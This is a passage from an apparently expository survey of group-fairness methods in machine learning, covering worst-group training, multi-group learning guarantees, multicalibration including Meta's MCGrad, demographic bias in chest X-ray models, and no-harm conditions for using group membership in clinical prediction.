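| FairFace (race) | Sex | 66.3 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Facet (visible face) | Sex | 64.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| HAM10000 (skin cancer) | Age | 84.7 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Fitz17k (skin cancer) | Skin type | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Waterbirds (bird type) | Background | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

The scores are percentage accuracies, except on the two skin datasets, where they are AUC out of 100. AUC is the chance that the model gives a random malignant case a higher risk score than a random benign one.

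Worst-group training beat the baseline for the worse-off group on only two of the seven datasets. On the other five, it did worse for that group, and on four of those it also did worse for the better-off group. RandAugment matched or beat the baseline on all seven, with an average gain of about 0.7 points. Many of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the consistency across datasets is stronger evidence than any single result.

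Tan and colleagues also credit RandAugment with consistent gains in parity, but their figures for the accuracy or AUC gap don't support that. The gap between the groups grew on five of the seven datasets, though sometimes by very little. On FairFace it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 points, even as the worse-off group gained 1.4 points. This is an improvement by the minimax standard, even though parity got worse.

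The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters during training, could matter more than the choice of fairness method. On Waterbirds, average-loss training scored 83.7 for the worse-off group with one common optimiser and 87.1 with another, compared with 84.5 for worst-group training. Tan and colleagues tried the better optimiser only with average-loss training, so it might have helped the other methods too. Comparing a carefully tuned fairness method with an untuned baseline can easily show an improvement that is due only to the tuning.

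Poor tuning doesn't explain the earlier results, though, because Sagawa and colleagues also searched over settings for average-loss training, and its accuracy on the worst group of birds was still only 63.7%. The main difference is how the two teams define the groups. NH-Fair divides the bird images by background alone, so the group "on land" combines the difficult waterbirds with the easy landbirds. With average-loss training, accuracy for the same type of bird differed between backgrounds by an average of 33 points, but the method looks fair on NH-Fair's measure because the gap is only 2.9 points when both types are combined. Worst-group training left the 33-point difference almost unchanged, presumably because it was protecting the wrong groups.

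NH-Fair also provides little evidence about small minorities. In each dataset, the smaller group made up roughly a quarter of the images or more, so average-loss training already gave it substantial weight. The main comparison uses one attribute at a time. Tan and colleagues ran one small test on combinations of race and age, which suggested that gaps between these groups could be severe and that tuning could reduce them with similar overall accuracy.

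The benchmark also does not show that developers can do without group labels. RandAugment does not use them in training, but Tan and colleagues used them to choose among the trained models. For average-loss training, they picked the model whose scores for the two groups came closest to the best score seen for each. Their strong baseline is therefore average-loss training plus a check of each group, which a developer without labels could not reproduce. However, a developer needs far fewer labels to check models than to train them.

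Tuning and augmentation are a sensible starting point for a developer with labelled validation data. Worst-group training is more promising when the model relies on a shortcut that fails for a small group the developer can identify.

### A group that nobody can predict

Suppose the bank has a third group whose repayment is almost random. One model has errors of 5%, 10% and 50% in the three groups, and another has 45%, 45% and 49%. Worst-group training selects the second, because its highest error is one percentage point lower. If no model could get the third group's error below 50%, that group would keep gaining weight until the other two hardly influenced training.

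Sampling noise can have a similar effect. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) presents a method that looks for the worst-served subgroup in each small batch of training images. It treats missed diagnoses and false alarms separately, looking for the subgroup whose sick patients get the lowest predicted risk and the one whose healthy patients get the highest. But a rare subgroup may have only one or two patients in a batch, so whether it ranks worst depends partly on chance.

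Mislabelled records are a particular problem for the method that works without group labels. If 5% of the training records are mislabelled, a good model will have high losses on them, so they will look like a badly served minority. The method then gives them extra influence, whereas traditional robust statistics would discard them as outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

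One response to unpredictable groups is to compare each group with the best model for that group, as multi-group guarantees do. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, argue that even this can mislead if it compares absolute amounts of loss. They instead measure how much of the possible improvement each group gets:

relative improvement = (baseline loss − model's loss) ÷ (baseline loss − lowest achievable loss)

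One method starts from a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everybody, and maximises the smallest relative improvement over that baseline in any group. This guarantees that no group does worse than under the baseline.

Han and colleagues give an example that uses age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota. Age was much more informative for non-white workers, whose loss could fall by about ten times as much as white workers' loss. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's own best model gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline and white workers −74%, so white workers would have been better off with the baseline. Their method gave both groups 57%.

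That looks fairer in percentage terms, which leave out the difference in scale. Under the first method, the two groups fell short of their best by about the same absolute amount. Under Han and colleagues' method, the shortfall was about ten times as large for non-white workers. If a given prediction error harms everyone equally, the first result is easier to defend. Equal percentages make more sense if the loss figures are not comparable between groups, and deciding whether they are requires knowing how much the errors harm the people concerned.

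## One model that must serve many overlapping groups

A multi-group guarantee compares the model's loss in each group with what other models achieve for the same group. An unpredictable group therefore does not dominate training, as it can when a developer minimises the highest group loss. The developer lists the groups, which may overlap, and picks a reference class, which is the set of models to compare with. The guarantee, which Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona formalised in 2021, is that for every listed group g,

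model's average loss in g ≤ lowest average loss of any reference model in g + ε

where ε (epsilon) is a small tolerance. The best reference model can be a different one for each group.

In the example of the bank with three groups, one model had errors of 5%, 10% and 50% and another had 45%, 45% and 49%. If these two models are the reference class and ε is one percentage point, the first model meets the guarantee. The second does not, because its errors are 40 points higher than the first model's in one group and 35 points higher in another. Comparing raw error rates would make the 50% look like the bank's main problem, although the bank can lower it by only one point. The guarantee also protects groups whose outcomes are easy to predict. A 10% error violates it if a reference model achieves 2% for that group, even if every other group has an error of 20%.

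The groups need not be demographic. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, mention rare, aggressive lung cancers, which a diagnostic model can often miss while still being accurate on average.

### Why one reference model is rarely enough

In the bank example, one model had errors of 5% in the large group and 30% in the small one, and the other had 8% and 10%. Neither model is within one point of the best error rate for both groups. The bank could meet the guarantee by using the first model for the large group and the second for the small one, which would give errors of 5% and 10% and an average of 5.5%, lower than either model alone.

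Serving two groups with one model is easy when nobody belongs to both. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with overlapping groups, retold here with loans. A third of applicants belong only to group 1, a third only to group 2 and a third to both. Half of those only in group 1 would repay, as would two-thirds of those in both groups and nobody only in group 2. The reference class contains just two models, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". Approving everyone has a lower error rate for group 1 as a whole (42% against 58%), and refusing everyone has a lower error rate for group 2 (33% against 67%), so group 1's best model approves the people who belong to both groups while group 2's best model refuses them.

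Training a separate model for every combination of group memberships, instead of one model for all, can leave very little data for each. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 records would provide an average of about ten for each. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) prove in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that this approach performs poorly when there are many groups.

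### Repairing a model one group at a time

Tosh and Hsu's simplest method, Prepend, builds a decision list. This is a series of "if" rules in which the first rule that applies to a person determines which model to use. The method starts with the reference model that has the lowest average loss and repeats two steps:

1. Search for a listed group and a reference model that would lower the group's loss by more than ε.
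2. Put a new rule at the top of the list, assigning that model to that group. If the search finds nothing, stop.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank has reference models A and B, and the listed groups are women and people aged 60 or over. The tolerance is five percentage points.

| Applicants | Number | Model A's mistakes | Model B's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 500 | 25 | 60 |
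| Women under 60 | 200 | 60 | 10 |
| Men aged 60 or over | 200 | 10 | 40 |
| Women aged 60 or over | 100 | 10 | 30 |

The method starts with model A because it makes fewer mistakes overall. Women's error rate is 23% under model A and 13% under model B, so the first repair assigns model B to women. This harms older women and raises the error rate for applicants aged 60 or over, as a group, from 7% to 13%. The second repair therefore assigns model A to everyone in that age group, which overrides the rule for women.

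| Decision list | Women's error | Older applicants' error | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: A | 23% | 7% | 105 |
| Women: B. Everyone else: A | 13% | 13% | 75 |
| Aged 60 or over: A. Other women: B. Everyone else: A | 7% | 7% | 55 |

The search now finds nothing more to repair. Women's error is about half the lowest error that either reference model could achieve alone, because the final list uses different models for younger and older women.

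The method must stop because every repair lowers the total number of mistakes. A repair lowers a group's error by at least ε, which is 0.05 here, and affects nobody outside the group. Each group has 300 members, so a repair removes at least 0.05 × 300 = 15 mistakes, and a bank that starts with 105 mistakes can make at most seven repairs.

Because the starting model is in the reference class, no listed group does more than ε worse than it would under average-loss training, at least on the training data. Older women happened to get the better model in this example, but they have no guarantee of their own unless the bank lists them as a group.

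The bank also cannot work out the right order of the rules from just the size of each group and each model's error in it. Tosh and Hsu construct two populations in which all these figures match, yet no single decision list works for both. The populations differ where the groups overlap, so the method has to check the combined model after each repair.

A bigger practical problem is that the finished list, unlike a model from worst-group training, needs each applicant's sex and age, which many lenders are not allowed to use.

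### How much data the guarantee needs

All this assumes that the error rates are known, but with real data the developer has to estimate them, which can require many records. For two groups and two reference models, Tosh and Hsu's bound on the sampling error (at 95% confidence) only falls to five percentage points with about 430,000 records from each group. Such bounds are very cautious, and a few hundred held-out records per group would usually be enough to check a finished model to that precision. The bounds are more useful for showing what makes the problem harder than for setting sample sizes.

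In general, the number of records Prepend needs grows roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the tolerance ε requires about eight times as much data. Tosh and Hsu have another method that needs only about four times as much, but it must keep a weight for every pair of a group and a model, which is impossible when there are too many pairs to list.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, found how much data is necessary. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic terms, the number of records is

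(d_G + d_H)/ε²

where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and of the reference models. Under mild conditions, no method can manage with fewer, even with unlimited computing power. Okoroafor also gives an algorithm that matches this lower bound without listing every pair, and a version of it that always gives the same person the same prediction.

The algorithm relies on a training routine that chooses a group and a model together. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, this joint choice can be intractable even when choosing the best group and choosing the best model are each easy on their own. As with subgroup audits, developers will have to settle for an imperfect search.

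The ε in this formula is a group's shortfall multiplied by its share of the population, so a small group can still have a large shortfall. Kearns and colleagues use the same weighting. To keep the unweighted shortfall below ε in every group whose share is at least γ, the algorithm needs (d_G + d_H)/(γ²ε²) records. If the smallest group is ten times smaller, the algorithm needs 100 times as many records.

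Okoroafor can reduce this to (d_H + log k)/(γε²) if nobody belongs to more than k groups and the developer can list each person's groups. For example, 18 yes-or-no attributes define 387 million groups, but each person belongs to only 262,144 of them, so log₂ k = 18. The table assumes d_H = 10, d_G = 18 and a tolerance of five points. It omits the constants, so only the ratios between the figures are meaningful.

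| Share of the smallest group | Records needed in general | Records needed if each person's groups can be listed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 million | 110,000 |
| 1% | 110 million | 1.1 million |

The last column grows at the same rate as the amount of data that must be collected to have enough for the smallest group alone. Collecting that much data is unavoidable.

A developer may prefer a guarantee that adapts to each group's size, so that a tiny group does not loosen the promise to a large one. Sun and colleagues study a method of this kind, for which the shortfall in a group is at most about

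√(log(number of models × number of groups) / number of records from the group)

With 1,000 reference models, going from 10 listed groups to 1,000 raises this bound by only 22%. If one group has a hundredth as many records as another, its bound is ten times as high. The shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of records in the group, if one model clearly beats every alternative in every part of the group. The developer doesn't need to know which groups meet this condition for the method to achieve the faster rate.

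A guarantee for every group at once can require more data than a guarantee for one group whose identity the developer does not yet know. Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) prove this in *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* for the case where every group has a perfect reference model. The extra data is needed because every group must appear in it. Suppose there are 100 groups that do not overlap, each with 1% of the population, and the developer has 300 records. Any given group has only a 5% chance of being missing from the data, but on average about five of the 100 groups will be missing, so the developer almost certainly has no records from at least one group. Reducing the chance that at least one group is missing to 5% takes about 760 records.

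The guarantee that matters for protecting disadvantaged groups is one that holds for all groups at once. If there are many groups, a method that is 95% reliable for each one can still be nearly certain to fail at least one of them.

### Multicalibration

The guarantees so far fix a loss in advance. Another approach is to make the model's predicted probabilities reliable for every group and leave the decision until later. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that among people with a predicted 60% chance of repaying, about 60% repay. It is multicalibrated if this is also true within every listed group. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, trace the idea to work on algorithmic fairness from 2018. For every group g and every predicted probability r, it requires that

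average of (outcome − prediction), among members of g with prediction r ≈ 0

where the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The usual definitions weight each gap by the number of people it affects, so small groups again get weaker protection.

The original way to achieve this is to find a group and a range of predictions where the model's predictions are too high or too low, shift those predictions, and repeat. Suppose the listed groups are everyone, women, and people aged 60 or over, and a model gives 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of repaying. If 56.5% of them repay, the model looks well calibrated overall, given a tolerance of five percentage points. But only 120 of the 300 women (40%) repay, and the rate is much lower for older women than for younger ones.

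| Correction | Men | Women under 60 | Women aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lower women's predictions by 20 points | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Lower predictions of 40% for older applicants by 20 points | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Raise women's remaining predictions of 40% by 10 points | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Share who repaid | 64% | 50% | 20% |

After the first correction, the average for women is right, but only because two errors in opposite directions cancel out. Checking older applicants reveals one error, and fixing it reveals the other. If 62.5% of older men repaid, no listed group is now off by more than five points at any predicted probability, so the process ends.

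It always ends, because each correction lowers the average squared difference between prediction and outcome by

(share of people whose predictions shift) × (size of the shift)²

For the first correction this is 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.012. The average squared error cannot fall below zero, and a model that gave everyone a 50% chance would have an error of 0.25. If the error starts at or below 0.25 and each correction shifts the predictions for at least 1% of people by at least five percentage points, there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

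Multicalibration does not have to lower accuracy, because the corrections reduce squared error. But it does make the model more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

This approach needs more data because every group must have enough people at each level of prediction. A group of 500 spread evenly over 20 levels provides only 25 records for each. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, standard correction methods need a number of records that grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance, and the best possible rate is 1/ε³. Okoroafor's rate for the multi-group guarantee is 1/ε². At a tolerance of 0.05, these terms equal 160,000, 8,000 and 400.

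### Choosing the utility after training

In Ben-Porat and colleagues' model, the regulator has to write an assumed utility into the rule. Multicalibrated probabilities let people postpone that choice. If a repaid loan is worth +1 to the borrower and a default costs d, the expected value of a loan is

p − d × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of repayment. With the uncorrected prediction of 60% and d = 1, a loan to an older woman appears to be worth +0.2. At the actual repayment rate of 20%, it is worth −0.6, so a lender trying to help these women would have harmed them.

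Younger women have a corrected repayment chance of 50%. If a repaid loan counts as +1, a loan to one of them is worth +0.25 on average when a default counts as −0.5, and −0.5 when a default counts as −2. A charity lending to people with savings and another lending to people at risk of eviction could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same predictions, without retraining the model.

*Omnipredictors* (2021) proves that if predictions are multicalibrated with respect to a class of reference models, a developer can choose any loss function from a broad family after training and convert the predictions into decisions with nearly as low a loss as the best model in that class. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains that this conversion takes much less computation than training a new model because it uses only the prediction for the person concerned.

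*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends omniprediction to losses that depend on information about the individual. This matters when the same default does more harm in one group than in another.

The original theorem covers losses that are convex, bounded and Lipschitz (a small change in the decision cannot cause a sudden jump in the loss). Later work replaces multicalibration with a weaker condition and covers some non-convex losses, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that the weaker condition is enough only for a restricted family of decisions. Each guarantee is relative to the reference class, not to the best possible decision.

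The theorem also leaves the hardest part of the utility mismatch unsolved, which is finding out what people gain or lose. A probability of repayment does not show how much a default would hurt the borrower. If the harm is greatest for women who have nowhere else to borrow, the bank needs accurate predictions for those women in particular, and multicalibration guarantees these only if the women are a listed group. The bank can also still use the probabilities to maximise its own profit.

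A regulator can still impose a rule on how the bank uses its predictions. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn one set of predictions into a classifier that meets a chosen fairness constraint, including for intersecting groups. This makes it easier to replace a bad rule, but the regulator still needs another way to tell that the rule is bad.

### MCGrad at Meta

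Standard multicalibration methods require a list of groups. In *MCGRAD* (2025), Tax, Haimovich and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to write one. Their method, MCGrad, needs only the features that define possible groups, such as age and country.

MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. A tree divides people by their features, and MCGrad adds the existing model's prediction as one more feature. A branch can then contain, for example, older women with predictions between 50% and 70%, the kind of group and score range that the manual method would have to search for. Each round of corrections changes the predictions, so MCGrad feeds the new ones back in and trains again. It stops when the error on held-out records no longer falls. If the first round does not help, it leaves the original model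 unchanged.

Tax and colleagues tested it on 11 public datasets, starting each time from logistic regression, a simple model. They measured multicalibration error for a very large collection of groups built from combinations of features and for a short list of groups chosen in advance.

| Method | Average reduction, many groups | Average reduction, short list |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
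| Recent method with small trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original correction method | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

Isotonic regression, a standard way to improve a model's overall calibration, does not use groups. MCGrad was the best method on 10 of the 11 datasets for the large collection of groups, but on only five for the short list. Its results on the short list are still good, because the two other multicalibration methods had direct access to that list and MCGrad did not. MCGrad's main advantage is that it protects groups nobody has specified.

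The error measure reflects how strong the statistical evidence is that the model is miscalibrated for the worst-served group, not how large the miscalibration is. A trivial miscalibration in a dataset of three million people can score higher than a serious one in a dataset of 10,000. A 56% reduction in the measure therefore does not mean that the group's predictions became 56% more accurate.

Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of production models, which together make over a million predictions per second. Tax and colleagues report results for 147 of them. For 27 models, they ran live experiments comparing MCGrad with Platt scaling, a simple adjustment to overall calibration. MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and Meta deployed it for those. For the other 120, they compared test results with and without MCGrad. Log loss improved for 88.7% of these models and overall calibration for 86%. The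 median improvement in log loss was a modest 1.4%. At least a tenth of the models got slightly worse, which Tax and colleagues attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

These production figures show that multicalibration is efficient enough to run at Meta's scale and is often good for the business. None of them is broken down by group, so they do not show that any badly served group benefited. MCGrad also adds another model trained on people's features, so part of the gain may simply come from more training.

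Globus-Harris and Livni Navon have since proved that this style of training produces multicalibrated predictions if the trees are expressive enough and the developer rounds the final predictions to a limited set of values. Their guarantee covers every listed group, whereas an earlier one by MCGrad's developers covered only an average over groups. This style of training does not necessarily need less data than the standard correction methods.

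### When ordinary training is enough

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, are less convinced that developers need a separate correction. They ran 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets. Correcting a model requires records it has not trained on, so they let the uncorrected models train on those records too. The comparison is fair because a developer with a fixed amount of data must also choose between using records for training and using them for correction.

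Hansen and colleagues found that models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well multicalibrated too. Multicalibration correction helped models that started out poorly calibrated, but methods for improving overall calibration were sometimes enough.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Every multicalibration correction lowers squared error, so a model whose squared error can't be lowered by such corrections is already multicalibrated. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this argument for networks large enough to represent the corrections. However, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the result does not identify which groups a given network will protect.

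Tax and colleagues say their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues, but much of the disagreement may come from what each team tested. Logistic regression is too rigid to learn many group-specific patterns, so it leaves more for MCGrad to fix than a flexible model would. A huge collection of possible groups is also more likely to include one with a real problem than a list of 15 or fewer. Meta's live experiments started from flexible models, but they measured overall performance. A developer with a flexible model and a short list of groups should probably check each group's calibration first and correct the model only if they find a problem.

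Such a check needs reliable outcome data. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, study training data with incomplete labels, such as records that identify some positive cases and leave everything else unlabelled. They found that models trained on such data were often less well calibrated. Their corrections work only if the developer knows why the labels are incomplete, so they cannot help when doctors have missed a disease in one group and nobody knows it.

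### Accurate predictions and unequal results

Neither guarantee requires equal outcomes, and better predictions can make outcomes less equal. If the bank in the calibration example lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 55%, it would lend to all 1,000 applicants before the corrections. Afterwards, it would lend to the 700 men and none of the women, 120 of whom would have repaid.

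Whether the women are worse off depends on their utility. If a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, lending to all of them would have given them an average welfare of −0.2, so they are better off without the loans. If they value the money whether or not they can repay it, they have lost 300 loans they wanted.

A model can also meet either guarantee while serving a group poorly. If every model in the reference class is wrong about half of a group's members, a useless model can match them. Giving every older woman a 20% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated for older women, but it doesn't distinguish the 20 who would repay from the 80 who would not. The bank would need features that tell them apart.

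## Medical prediction: a guarantee that no group loses by disclosing who it is

An AI model can match radiologists at reading chest X-rays overall and still miss disease more often in some groups, with Black women among the worst served. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. To check for pneumonia, CheXzero measures whether an X-ray better fits a sentence saying the patient has pneumonia or one saying the patient does not.

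On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero was at least as accurate as three radiologists at detecting three conditions. But the share of cases it missed varied much more between groups than the radiologists' did, with an especially large gap between white men and Black women. The size of that gap is very uncertain, because only about 15 of the X-rays were of Black women if the sample had the same mix of patients as the full Stanford collection.

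A larger test used 357,167 X-rays from MIMIC, a dataset from a Boston hospital. Here a missed diagnosis meant labelling a sick patient's X-ray "no finding". Women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 had higher rates of missed diagnosis than others, and the rate for Black women was higher still. CheXzero missed disease in women aged 18 to 40 about 20 percentage points more often than in women over 80. In a Spanish dataset, the rates for men and women differed by more than 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and by 24 points for one.

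Groups with more missed diagnoses tended to have fewer false alarms. This happens when a model gives some groups lower risk scores and the hospital uses one cut-off for everybody. A lower cut-off for young women would catch more disease but also cause more false alarms, so part of the gap may come from the cut-off and not from the model failing to recognise disease in these patients.

Later tests fit that explanation. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models, including CheXzero, using measures such as AUC that do not depend on a cut-off. It found clear gaps by age and smaller ones by sex and race, but did not examine combinations of these characteristics. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on MIMIC. For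 a given finding, the AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups averaged 0.07, but no group did consistently worse, and each group's average AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77. With a cut-off applied, false positive rates differed between groups by about twice as much as AUC did.

Better training can help nearly every group without closing the gaps between them. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained first on 565,000 synthetic X-rays and then on 66,000 real ones. This improved results on MIMIC, compared with training on the real images alone, for seven of eight groups defined by sex and race. The eighth group, Asian women, saw no significant change. The gap in missed diagnoses between the best and worst of these groups fell from 26 to 21 points, but the gap in AUC stayed at 0.149.

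### Two conditions for using group membership

A hospital usually knows a patient's sex and age, and often their race, so it could give this information to the model. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) proposed training a separate classifier for each group where law and ethics permit. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) suggested judging such classifiers by whether each group would prefer its own treatment to another group's, even if the results are unequal.

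Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, turned these ideas into a no-harm guarantee for fields such as medicine. Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h on new patients from group g. The hospital has a model h_g for each group, and a pooled model h₀ that ignores group membership. For every group g, they require

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k) for every other group k

The first condition, rationality, means that a group does at least as well with its own model as with the pooled one. The second, envy-freeness, means that the group would not do better with another group's model. If both hold, no group can lower its error rate by withholding or misreporting its membership.

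This is a multi-group guarantee whose only reference models are the pooled model and the other groups' models. Like other guarantees of this kind, it allows the gaps between groups to grow. It also doesn't ensure any improvement, because a hospital can satisfy both conditions by using the pooled model for everyone.

In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) apply the same conditions to a single model that takes group membership as an input, so h_g is the model's prediction when a patient reports belonging to group g. They find that adding this input can make predictions worse for some of the groups that provide it.

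### One term for sex and one for age

Their simplest example has 101 patients and no information besides sex and age.

| Group | Patients | Condition | Errors, pooled model | Errors, model with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | All healthy | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | All ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | All ill | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 27 | All healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 |

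The pooled model can't distinguish the patients, so it calls them all healthy, the more common answer. The other model adds one term for sex and one for age. For example, it could use

score = −1 + 2 (if female) + 2 (if young)

and predict illness when the score is positive. Older men score −1, while young men and older women score +1, so the model is right about all three groups. Young women score +3, and the model wrongly predicts that they are all ill.

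Different weights would not fix this. If being young is enough to raise a man's score above zero, and being female is enough to raise an older patient's, then a young woman's score is higher still. The model can classify any three of the four groups correctly, but not all four. Training to minimise average loss misclassifies young women because they are the smallest group, by one patient.

Total errors fall by about half, but both conditions fail for young women. They would do better with the pooled model, and a young woman who claimed to be an older man would get a correct prediction. Adding a term for the combination, such as −4 for patients who are both young and female, fixes this. Their score is then −1, and the model makes no errors.

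### What happened on clinical data

A milder version of this occurred in records from 1,152 patients screened for sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding sex and age to a model lowered its error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. Error fell most for women under 30, by 11.3 percentage points. But it rose by 2.6 points for women aged 60 or over and by 2.8 points for men under 30, which is about three more errors among the older women and one more among the young men.

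Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested several kinds of model on new patients from six clinical datasets. The table shows results for logistic regression on the five datasets that use sex and age. Each figure is the percentage-point change in error compared with a pooled model, so a positive number means more mistakes.

| Prediction task | Terms for sex and age: all patients | Terms for sex and age: worst-affected group | Separate models: all patients | Separate models: worst-affected group |
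|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnea | +1.0 | +9.6 | −7.0 | +7.8 |
| Heart disease | +1.3 | +6.8 | −2.6 | +8.4 |
| Heart patients in intensive care, many hospitals | +0.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 | +8.6 |
| Heart patients in intensive care, one hospital | −0.3 | +0.1 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Death in intensive care | +0.2 | +2.5 | −3.2 | +0.6 |

Adding terms for sex and age raised the overall error on four of these five datasets, so patients who disclosed these details got slightly worse predictions on average. Separate models did much better on average, but in three datasets they raised one group's error by about 8 points, probably because some groups had too few records to train on. In the sixth dataset, which uses HIV status and age, separate models raised one group's error by 23 points.

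According to the paper's text, adding a term for each attribute significantly increased at least one group's error on four of the six datasets. The results table, however, shows such increases on five datasets, for 13 of the 28 groups. The researchers used a 10% significance level, so about three of those 13 could be false alarms.

No single repair worked in every case. Separate models removed every violation for heart patients at one hospital. Among heart patients in the multi-hospital dataset, replacing the terms for sex and age with one term for each combination of the two removed the violation for older men but created one for older women.

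The most detailed case is a model that predicts whether patients with acute kidney injury will die in intensive care. It uses records from 2,066 patients, grouped by sex and race. According to the paper's table, adding terms for sex and race lowered the overall error by 1.4 points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 for men who were neither Black nor white. (The text gives a wider range of gains and losses.) The error for men who were neither Black nor white would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

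Giving these two groups the pooled model removed the harm. Separate models did better still, reducing Black men's error by 15.6 points compared with the pooled model. The model with terms for sex and race lowered Black women's error by 3.5 points, which met the rationality condition, but it was still wrong about 55.5% of them, worse than tossing a coin. A model trained only on Black women lowered their error by 33 points, though the paper's text gives 37. The test set had only about 400 patients, so the exact figures for smaller groups are unreliable, but a model can clearly pass a no-harm test and still be useless to a group.

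### Choosing which groups get their own model

If separate models fail for want of data, a hospital can split its patients only where splitting helps. Dwork and colleagues suggested transfer learning, in which a small group's model also learns from other groups' records. Ustun and colleagues point out that groups could still be worse off in the experiments that tested this. Their own method builds a tree of models:

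1. Start with the pooled model for everybody.
2. Try splitting one of the existing groups by another attribute, and train a model for each part. Keep the split that carries the least risk of breaking either condition.
3. Repeat until no split is possible, saving each version of the tree.
4. Test every version on held-out patients, and discard those that significantly harm a group. From the rest, choose the one with the lowest error for its worst-off group.

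The result might be one model for all women and separate models for younger and older men. The tests still check every combination of sex and age.

On five datasets, two of them medical, this method produced no statistically significant violations on new data, while separate logistic regressions for every combination produced five. On the sleep apnea data, the method used only two models for six groups and reduced one group's error by 31 points. On a dataset about rearrests, the method's caution limited its gains. Its largest gain for any group was 2.2 points, compared with 11.5 for the separate regressions, which broke the conditions three times.

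### When a test can detect harm

In a small group, finding no significant violation is weak evidence that the guarantee holds. The sleep apnea data include 48 women under 30, so a test set of one-fifth of the patients would include about ten of them. A standard exact test at the 10% level, comparing the pooled model with the group's own model, can't detect harm unless the pooled model is right and the group's own model is wrong for at least four of those ten women. With six groups, checking both conditions takes 36 comparisons, and the usual correction for that many tests raises the minimum from four women to nine.

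Like the "optimist" test for small subgroups, Ustun and colleagues' method passes a model unless the data show harm. For sensitive information, the opposite default seems better. A hospital would ask for HIV status only after showing that patients who disclose it get better predictions.

Proving a benefit in advance takes far more data. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that a gain ε over the pooled model on the training data will carry over to new patients, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of patients n in the group satisfies

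n ≥ (4D × ln(2n/D + 1) + ln(8/δ)) / ε²

where D is the VC dimension of the models. For D = 10 and 95% confidence, a 10-point gain requires about 36,000 patients in the group and a 5-point gain about 170,000. Like similar bounds, this one is very cautious, but few hospitals have even the few hundred patients that a held-out test would need in every combination of age, sex and race.

### Better than what, and for whom?

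The guarantee's value depends on the quality of the pooled model. If a developer trains that model carelessly, almost any use of group membership will look like an improvement. The NH-Fair benchmark showed how much careful tuning can strengthen such a baseline. For a hospital that plans to replace radiologists with CheXzero, the right comparison is with the radiologists, because Black women might do better with their own model than with CheXzero and still do worse than with their current radiologists.

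The guarantee also applies only to a group's average. If a personalised model corrects ten errors in a group and introduces eight new ones, the group's error rate falls, but eight people who would have had a correct prediction now get a wrong one.

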